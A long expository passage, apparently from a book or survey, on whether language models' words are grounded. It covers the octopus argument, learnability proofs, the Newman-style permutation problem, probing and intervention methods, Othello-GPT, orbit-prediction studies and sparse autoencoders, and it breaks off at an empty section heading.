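The sets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum, because finding the minimum becomes very hard as a dictionary grows. Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets, each containing both Core and Satellite words. On average, people learn Core words earlier and use them more often than other words, and Satellite words are more concrete, but these differences are modest.

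A real learner would probably need more words than this, because the analysis used only the most common meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order, and because dictionary definitions are only approximate. The analysis also assumes that perception and action ground the basic words. The graph shows only that some words must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, and that a few hundred might be enough.

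### Five senses of "grounding"

Harnad uses "grounding" to mean a connection between words and the senses, but other researchers use it to mean quite different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of the term, which they illustrate with the word "dog".

Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world, so that "dog" is about dogs. A map of Paris and the name "Paris" both have it, because both are about the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to perception or action, as when "dog" is tied to a visual image of a dog. Relational grounding connects a representation to other representations, as when "dog" is tied to "pet" and "furry". A child who accepts that bachelors are unmarried men has some relational grounding for "bachelor".

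In communicative grounding, speakers work towards a shared understanding of what was said, as when you mention "the dog" and I ask whether you mean the neighbour's. Epistemic grounding connects an expression to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had epistemic grounding because it searched a collection of medical rules to suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms.

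Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Linking words to a database only connects them to more symbols, and two speakers can coordinate on what "dog" refers to only if it can refer to something. They apply the same reasoning to Harnad's own solution. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to a visual representation, but one can still ask why that representation is about dogs. If it is about dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance provides the grounding, and that would need its own theory. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, but thinks the problem remains unsolved for vectors.

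The objection to Harnad is fair, but perhaps a little hasty. His iconic representations come from patterns that objects project onto the senses, so they are connected to those objects. But he doesn't explain why that connection makes them represent a dog and not, say, the light coming from it. A model trained only on text lacks even this connection. It does have many relations among words, and the question is whether these can produce reference or make it unnecessary.

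### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that relations among words can't supply grounding. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

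The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do when messages looked similar. Later, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to turn a few sticks into a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help her because it can't connect the words with bears or sticks. They say it also couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

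The argument behind the story starts from a definition of meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs that belong together. For example, M pairs the sentence "Open the window!" with the intent to get somebody to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.

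One can object that this standard is too strict. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the argument to a distinction between what a speaker means on some occasion and what an expression generally means in the language. A system might learn the general meaning of "window" without recovering anyone's intentions. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They hold that general meanings also involve something outside language, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. A critic therefore has to show that text can supply this connection or defend a theory of meaning that doesn't require it.

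Their next premise is that a language model's training data contain only form, by which they mean the observable marks of language. This is true by definition, since they call a system a language model only if it is trained only to predict strings. But few of today's chatbots fit the definition, because developers also train them on images and fine-tune them to give helpful and accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that both practices have become more common since they first wrote about the problem in 2023. The premise still holds for the text-prediction stage of training.

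Even at that stage, the text still depends on the world, because the people who wrote it live there. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it bears the world's imprint. *Understanding AI* (2024) makes a similar point and concludes that language models already have an elementary semantic grounding. Harnad (2024) is more cautious. *Language Writ Large* suggests that regularities inherent in language at a very large scale may help ChatGPT do as well as it does, but maintains that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to their referents. Neither suggestion settles the matter, because a learner can use the imprint only if it can work out what made it.

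Bender and Koller's remaining premise is that a learner can't do so, because form alone carries too little signal to recover the relation M. They support this with the octopus example, which rests partly on a prediction that the octopus's replies will eventually give it away. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that newer models often produce plausible answers to such requests, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. The octopus is at somewhat of a disadvantage in this comparison, because it has overheard only two people, while a language model's training text contains a great deal about bears and weapons. But the prediction has not held up well for language models.

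Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that A might never notice the switch. Many readers will still feel that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. If so, this intuition never depended on the failed replies, and better chatbots can't refute it, but no behavioural evidence supports it any longer. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) knew of no definitive reason why models of this kind could not come to understand language, although they did not find it obvious that such models could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided.

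### What a learner can get from assertions

The premise about too little signal can be stated mathematically if English is replaced with a programming language. Bender and Koller had also imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any record of what the programs output. One objection is that programmers write tests into their code and expect most of them to pass, so a model trained on many of them gets clues about what the code does. In Python, for example, the line "x = 3" might be followed by "assert x == 3", which checks that x has the value 3.

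Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such clues could take a learner. They gave it much more than real text would. The learner can choose any two expressions e and e′ and any context κ (the code before and after), and ask whether the expressions have the same value there:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

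The learner then has to turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't make any queries, receives two of these representations and a context, and must determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If this program is always right, the learner has emulated the meanings of the language.

Merrill and colleagues first proved that this is possible for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is such a language, because 2+2 is 4 in any sum. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shorter ones first, until it finds one with the same value. That string's place in the order becomes the representation. The first match for "2+2" and "3+1" is "4", so both get the same representation, while "2+3" gets a different one because its first match is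 "5". The search always ends, because the learner will at worst reach the expression itself.

Variables and pronouns don't behave like this, because "x" or "it" can stand for different things in different places. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages to show that this can make emulation impossible. Every program in these languages defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n is smaller than M. The program includes the value of n, but M is hidden, is the same throughout a language, and may be infinite. The learner must represent leq() and True so that the second program can determine for which n they are equal.

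If M is infinite, the two are always equal, and every question gets the answer 1. The learner has to stop asking at some point, so suppose the largest n it has tried is 100. If M had been 101, it would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But with n = 101, leq() is True in the language where M is infinite and False in the language where M is 101, because 101 is not smaller than 101. The second program therefore makes a mistake in one of the two languages, and asking more questions only moves the mistake to a larger number.

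The proof depends on the demanding requirement that, after a finite number of questions, the learner make no errors in contexts of any length. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, a learner can find out what it needs to know about M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. They also assume that the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of an English sentence often depends on the state of the world. They expect this dependence on the world to make English harder to learn, but do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages. A person given only the same answers would also fail to find M, so the result is about how much assertions reveal and is not specific to neural networks.

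In the positive result, the learner assigns the same number to "2+2" and "4", but nothing connects that number to the quantity four. Merrill and colleagues count this as understanding because two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same meaning. They accept that an ungrounded system can't have meaning if meaning consists in identifying objects in the world. The theorem therefore establishes what Coelho Mollo and Millière call relational grounding.

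### Conceptual role and matching structures

Some philosophers think that relations of this kind make up most of meaning. According to conceptual role semantics, an expression gets its meaning from its role in thought and inference. Someone understands "and" if they infer "A and B" from the two statements A and B, and infer each statement from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. On their view, meaning depends largely on how a system's internal states relate to one another, so we have to examine those states, rather than the model's training data and objective, to determine whether it has any.

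If they are right, the octopus argument fails because its definition of meaning is wrong. Their view is attractive for words like "and", "bachelor", and "unicorn", which has a meaning although there are no unicorns. It is less convincing for "coconut". The octopus might draw all the right inferences about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out, and it would then seem to lack part of the word's meaning.

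Anders Søgaard has proposed a way relations could help a system pick things out. Eichholtz (2023) describes and criticizes the proposal in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. A language model arranges words in one vector space, and a vision model arranges pictured objects in another. If the two arrangements have the same geometry, a system could match them, so that the vector for "coconut" falls on the vectors that the vision model computes from pictures of coconuts. Eichholtz reports experimental evidence that the geometries can correspond. Further experiments are needed to show how closely they correspond and whether a system could find the match without labelled pairs. The proposal also faces a problem of principle, even if the correspondence is perfect.

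### Relabelling the months

The twelve month words can be paired one-to-one with the twelve months in 12! = 479,001,600 ways. Suppose a system's only information about the words is which one "comes just after" which, with "January" coming just after "December". A pairing preserves this relation if the months follow one another in the same order as the words paired with them. The month paired with "January" therefore determines the rest. If "January" goes with April, then "February" goes with May, "March" with June, and so on around the circle. So 12 pairings preserve the relation, and only one of them is correct.

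A less informative relation allows more pairings. If the system records only which word "is next to" which, the circle can also run backwards, so that "January" goes with April and "February" with March, for a total of 24 pairings.

The relation therefore rules out nearly all of the 479 million possibilities, and fixing a single word would eliminate the other eleven. ("Is next to" requires two fixed words, and they can't be six months apart, because reversing the circle around January and July leaves both in place.) As with the dictionaries, a small set of known words is enough to determine the rest. But without at least one fixed word, the relation doesn't determine the correct pairing. The example is also a problem for conceptual role semantics. Each month word has exactly one word before it and one after it, so all twelve have the same role, and "January" and "July" would be synonyms if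 the calendar were all there was to their meaning.

Real month words have many other relations. In texts from the northern hemisphere, "snow" occurs more often with "January" than with "July". If "snow" refers to snow, and the month words that occur with it most must refer to the months when most snow falls, only the correct pairing of words and months is left. But something also has to determine what "snow" refers to. Suppose "heatwave" goes with "July" as "snow" goes with "January". If we shift every month word by six months, and let "snow" refer to heatwaves and "heatwave" to snow, every relation still holds. Links to "cold", "white" or "sledge" might rule out this swap, but then something has to determine what those words refer to.

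A defender of Søgaard's proposal can answer that this regress needn't go on forever, because the vocabulary of a language is far less regular than a calendar. With tens of thousands of words and many kinds of relation among them, there may be only one pairing of words with things that preserves all those relations. In that case, no word's referent would have to be fixed in advance.

This answer takes for granted what the relations themselves stand for. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that any collection with enough members has some relation with the required structure, so someone who knows only the structure knows little more than how many things there are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later argued similarly against the idea that the truth of our sentences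 could determine what our words refer to.

To apply the argument to the months, let π be any rearrangement of the twelve. Suppose each word that referred to a month a now refers to π(a), and "comes just after" now stands for the relation that holds between π(a) and π(b) exactly when a comes just after b. Every sentence about the order of the months then keeps its truth value. For instance, if π swaps March and October, "March" now refers to October, and "comes just after" stands for an odd relation in which October follows February and April follows October. The sentence "March comes just after February" is therefore still true.

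This works for all 479,001,600 rearrangements. There were only 12 before because we assumed that "comes just after" had its ordinary meaning. Without that assumption, fixing the meaning of "January" still leaves 11! = 39,916,800 possibilities for the other words. Adding more words and relations does not help, because we can reinterpret those the same way.

One response is that some relations are better candidates than others. Months really do follow one another in time, whereas the relation with March and October exchanged is artificial. Maley ruled out the thermometer with scrambled heights in much the same way. This restriction seems reasonable, but something must make the system's words stand for the natural relation, and the relations among the words can't do this because they are the same under both interpretations. Putnam argued that adding a theory of how words connect to the world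 wouldn't help, because one could reinterpret the words of that theory too. Searle dismissed the cameras and microphones on similar grounds. But a causal connection between a word and a thing can exist without being described, so Putnam's point doesn't exclude the possibility that such connections fix what words refer to.

Søgaard's proposal is less exposed to Newman's objection than a purely verbal system would be, because the distances between vectors are facts about the two models that nobody is free to reinterpret. The vision model's vectors also depend on light from coconuts. But the match between the two models' vectors passes on a connection with the world that the vision model must already have. In a model trained only on text, any such connection would have to come from the history of the text, which was written by people who had seen snow in January. Whether such a history is enough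 depends on what it takes for an internal state to refer to something.

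## How to tell whether a network encodes and uses something

Before asking whether anything in a language model refers to rectangles, we have to find an internal state that differs between rectangles and other shapes, and then check whether it affects what the model does. A network encodes a property if its hidden states carry information about that property, and it uses the information if its output depends on it. Researchers test for encoding mainly with probes, and for use mainly with interventions.

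### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from a network's hidden states, while the network itself stays unchanged. Suppose we describe four shapes to a language model by their corners and record one hidden state for each description. We label it 1 if the shape is a rectangle and 0 if it is a slanted parallelogram. If hidden states had only two numbers, the data might look like this (the values are invented):

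| Hidden state h | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 |

Neither number separates the two kinds of shape by itself. The first number is 1 for both a rectangle and a parallelogram, and the second number of one parallelogram, 2, falls between those of the two rectangles. A linear probe therefore takes a weighted sum of the numbers, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability:

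p(rectangle | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w and the constant b start at zero, which gives every shape a probability of 0.5. Training then moves w towards the hidden states whose probability was too low and away from those whose probability was too high. With a step size of 0.5, the first update gives w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. The rectangles then score 3.5 and 2.5, but the parallelograms score 1 and 0, which is still too high, so the next update lowers b. The values w = (1, 1) and b = −2.5, for example, separate the shapes. Both rectangles then score 1.5, a probability of 0.82, and both parallelograms score −1.5, a probability of 0.18.

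We test the probe on descriptions it has not seen. For example, a new hidden state (2, 2) scores 1.5, so the probe classifies the shape as a rectangle, and we can check whether it is one. Accuracy on the training examples means little, because a linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers can fit any labels on 4,097 examples unless those examples all lie in one hyperplane.

If a property has more than two values, the probe has a row of weights for each value and applies softmax to the scores. If the property is a quantity, such as the rectangle's width, the probe's prediction is w·h + b. Researchers then usually report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

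### What high accuracy leaves open

Even if the probe classifies 97% of new descriptions correctly, it may have done most of the computation needed to identify rectangles itself. A hidden state that preserves the corner coordinates contains enough information to tell whether the shape is a rectangle, and a probe with several layers could learn to compare the sides. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

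Even a simple probe can exploit a shortcut in the input. If descriptions of rectangles often contain the words "right angle", a linear probe can score well by detecting those words. Its score would then show only that the network encodes which words it has read, which we already knew.

The probe may also find real information in a direction that the network doesn't use. Suppose the later layers in our example use h only by taking its dot product with (1, −1). For the rectangle at (3, 1), this gives 2. If we subtract (2, 2), the state becomes (1, −1). The probe now scores it −2.5 and classifies it as a parallelogram, but the dot product is still 2, so the network's output doesn't change.

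### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "adjective". For comparison, they constructed a control task by giving every word a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. "Rectangle" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

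selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. It also often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural name in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe had combined the plural ending with the fact that the word was part of a name, in a way that ELMo had not.

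An untrained network provides another baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's embeddings for individual words but replaced the layers above them with layers that had random weights. A linear probe still identified 96.3% of the parts of speech, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Most of this accuracy evidently comes from the identity of each word. But the probe on the second layer was much more selective than the one on the untrained network (31.4 against 20.6), which suggests that it relied less on the word's identity and more on something ELMo had learned about the word's context. *A failure of Imagination* takes the same precaution by retraining its shape-counting probes on a randomly initialised language model.

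Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task and would therefore count as unselective, although other experiments on the same probe suggested otherwise. This may be because hidden states make words easy to identify, which would also make a random tag for each word easy to learn. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features, not that the property is absent.

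*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that needs no such tuning of the probe. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The total includes the bits needed to learn or describe the probe, so a large probe that memorises its training data gains little. Other researchers still use control tasks, but design them around the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when the experimenters patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurred. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, and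 all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it.

### Harding's three conditions

None of these baselines would have shown that the network in our example ignored the information the probe accurately decoded. Showing that requires an intervention. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding combines both kinds of test. She proposes that a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a hidden state could in principle misrepresent the property.

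A successful probe is enough for the information condition. Let Z be the property, such as whether a shape is a rectangle, and H(Z) our uncertainty about it before we look at the hidden state, measured in bits. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains. The probe's average loss on new examples (the number of bits by which the right answers surprised it) can't be lower than H(Z | h) in the long run. If half the shapes are rectangles, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.82 has a loss of about 0.29 bits, so the hidden states carry at least 0.71 bits about whether the shape is a rectangle.

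Harding would test for use by removing the information and looking for a specific kind of damage. Suppose a model is completing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses a representation of whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" at 99%, its performance might be worse, but that would not be evidence that it had used the information about number.

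The intervention must meet two further requirements. It must make the property harder to read for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, because otherwise the network might keep using a second copy. It must also leave other properties roughly unchanged. In our example, subtracting (2, 2) might also have changed what the state encodes about the shape's width. An experimenter can't train every possible probe or check every other property, so Harding treats the requirements as an ideal that experiments can approach. One practical safeguard is to compare the edit with random edits of the same size.

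Misrepresentation matters because carrying information about something is not enough to make a state right or wrong about it. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses, who at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal states still vary with the scene as systematically as anyone else's and carry just as much information about it. We can call those states wrong only if we consider what the person does with them.

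Harding's test for this is to correct the hidden state. In one of her hypothetical cases, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the hidden state until the probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports the researcher's explanation.

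*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, and prefers an account of representation that doesn't depend on a particular task. The condition seems worth keeping for practical purposes because it leads to predictions about when a model will fail and how to fix it. However, because the experimenter chooses the task and supplies the correct label, the test can show that BERT processes a word as if it were a noun, but not that the state is about nouns independently of our interpretation. Harding sets that question aside and doesn't claim that her conditions are necessary and sufficient. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, similarly hold that correlation is not enough and that a state must play a causal role in the system. This requirement still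 leaves the disjunction problem of explaining why a state means "dog" rather than "dog or badly lit horse".

### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to test both encoding and use involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model only on lists of the names of squares where players had placed discs. They did not give it the board or the rules, but it learned to predict moves that were nearly always legal.

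Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer recovered the board with few errors, far fewer than the same kind of probe made on an untrained network.

To see whether the model used this information, they edited it. They chose a disc and adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe's output showed that the disc had changed colour. They repeated this at later layers so that those layers wouldn't restore the original board. The model's predicted moves then mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board, even for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the model can't have memorised what follows them. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because they could predict specifically how the edit would change the output.

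Neel Nanda and colleagues later corrected the account of how the model encodes the board. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labelling it black or white. Linear probes then worked well, and adding a direction to the hidden state was enough to change a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board.

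Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the discs are labelled. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when (s, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These four points are the corners of a square, with the black cases at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the white cases. The colour depends on the product s × t, which a linear probe can't compute, but whose disc it is depends only on s. So the original probes had learned part of the task themselves, by converting "mine" and "yours" into colours, and linear probes did poorly because of the labels the experimenters chose.

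### Boards and orbits in new tasks

The edits changed the model's predictions of legal moves, the same task it had been trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models also rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained Othello models further on small sets of games in which every board position had a random label of 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should then predict the same label for two different games that led to the same board, and should often predict different labels for different boards.

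Vafa and colleagues measured separately how well a model treats identical boards alike and how well it distinguishes different ones, since a model that always answered 1 would do the first but not the second. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had, if anything, lowered both scores. The Othello models tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained Mamba, a model of another design, to reconstruct the board, it often placed discs wrongly but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

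These results are compatible with the earlier edits, because a model can contain and use the information needed to choose a legal move without having a complete board available for other purposes. Vafa and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which an Othello model's computations looked like a collection of heuristics. This finding is compatible with the probe results too, since many small rules could together produce a board that a probe can read.

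Their main experiment concerned planets. They simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer of 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of positions. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned to predict orbits by representing these quantities, it should need few examples to learn to predict the force.

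After further training on a small share of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's formula every time.

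Unlike an ordinary probe, the test measures how the model uses what it knows. But a failure is harder to interpret, because a model could encode a quantity that further training fails to exploit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the problem to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so two neighbouring positions began with unrelated embeddings, just as 120 and 121 do in Llama 3. Even once the embeddings had been trained, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from them with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances.

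Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them robust, and varied how many past positions the model could see. The results depended strongly on this number:

| Positions the model sees | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that the model with two positions calculates forces, as Newton did, while the model with 100 positions fits an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. The Keplerian model predicted the orbit more accurately, so a lower prediction error does not indicate a more Newtonian model.

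The difference in R² fits this account, but it comes only from linear probes. In these simulations the sun's mass never varies, so its pull depends only on the planet's position and is a fixed function of the input. If the Keplerian model makes its predictions without force, its score of 0.9 shows how well a probe can do on a quantity the network does not use. A more decisive test would change the force encoded in a hidden state and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

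### Encoding a map without using it

A model can also acquire a structure from its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) place unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", on a grid and take a random walk between neighbouring words. The prompt contains only the resulting list of words. Park and colleagues had earlier found that the hidden states for these words gradually take on the grid's arrangement.

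One of the measures of this arrangement, the Dirichlet energy, compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all pairs:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|² / Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For example, three words in a row, "apple", "chair" and "river", might have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their hidden states. The squared distances add up to 2 for neighbouring pairs and 6 for all pairs, so E = 2/6, or 0.33. If "chair" and "river" swap positions but keep their hidden states, E rises to 5/6, or 0.83. A low E means that the hidden states reflect the layout.

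Lepori and colleagues confirmed the effect in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, then tested whether the models could use the map. They call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it doesn't. When the models just had to continue the walk, they reliably chose a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to give the next word in their reply, after a few formatting tokens, they did much worse, even though the layout was just as visible in their hidden states.

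In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. All four models did poorly, with the best results at about 40% on a four-by-four grid for both one-step and two-step rules. For a one-step rule, guessing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would give 33%. When the prompt included each word's coordinates, some of the models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not their only difficulty.

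In the examples of the rule, the hidden states for the words also reflected the grid less faithfully than during the walk. This suggests that the map was largely missing where the model needed it, rather than present but unused. Lepori and colleagues did not edit the map, so the evidence that it is inert comes from the models' behaviour. The models' success at continuing the walk is also weak evidence that they use the map, because a model could repeat transitions it has already seen.

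*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) addresses this last possibility with an experiment. Each place on a hidden grid could produce any of four words, and the prompt left out certain transitions between words from neighbouring places. The model still favoured these unseen transitions over transitions between places that weren't neighbours. So a model can go beyond copying when it continues a walk, although it may not be able to apply the same layout to a different task.

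Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better but not well. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each, all from 2025. Some did reasonably well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. The hidden states of these commercial models are not public, so we cannot tell whether the models encoded the grid but failed to use it, or never worked it out.

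### Sparse autoencoders

All these probes look for a property that somebody thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders search for directions in hidden states without any labels. The method rests on the idea that a network may encode many more features than its hidden states have numbers, with only a few of them active at a time. An autoencoder converts the hidden state into a longer list of feature values and then reconstructs it:

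f = ReLU(Eh + c)  ĥ = Df + d

E and D are learned matrices, c and d are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous feature values, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The autoencoder could reconstruct this state exactly from the first two directions with the values 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or from the third direction alone with the value 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature. Researchers then examine the texts that activate this feature and name it, for example, "four-sided shapes".

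The name given to an autoencoder feature rests on a correlation, so it needs the same checks as a probe. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the random-network baseline and found that features from autoencoders trained on untrained transformers scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained transformers. So a feature can be easy to name without being something the network has learned. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random starting values, and only about 30% of the features recurred. This makes it hard to treat the resulting list as the network's own set of features.

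Sparse autoencoders have also performed no better than simpler tools in some comparisons. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes on autoencoder features under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage over probes on the original hidden states. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same year that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. These comparisons cover properties that already have labels. An autoencoder may still suggest a feature that nobody had thought to probe for, and researchers can then test that feature by changing it and checking the model's output.

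## What text puts into a language model's vectors

Probes can recover the order of the months or the latitude of Paris from the hidden states of models trained only on text. The distributional hypothesis, which Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed in different versions in the 1950s, helps to explain how. It holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "January" and "February" both appear near "snow" and "frost", so a learner that represents words by their neighbours will give the two months similar vectors, even if it has no other information about winter.

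This explains why the two vectors are close together, but not why all twelve months lie on a circle. A theory published in 2026 derives the circle from how often words occur together.

### Pointwise mutual information

Two common words will often occur together by accident, so raw counts are a poor measure of association. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed frequency with the one we would expect by chance:

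PMI(i, j) = log [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)]

Here Pᵢ is the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding i and j within a few words of each other. Suppose "December" has a probability of 0.001 and "snow" has a probability of 0.002. If the two words were unrelated, they would occur together with a probability of 2 in a million. If the actual probability is 8 in a million, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. PMI is 0 for unrelated words and negative for words that occur together less often than they would by chance.

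Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a close relative of PMI:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

For "December" and "snow" this gives 6/5, or 1.2. The two measures nearly agree when the ratio is close to 1, but M* always stays between −2 and 2. Karkada and others had shown earlier that training word2vec, a program from 2013 that gives each word a single fixed vector, approximately amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match these associations:

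wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ M*ᵢⱼ

So if we know the associations, we can calculate the arrangement of the vectors without training anything.

### Four seasons on a circle

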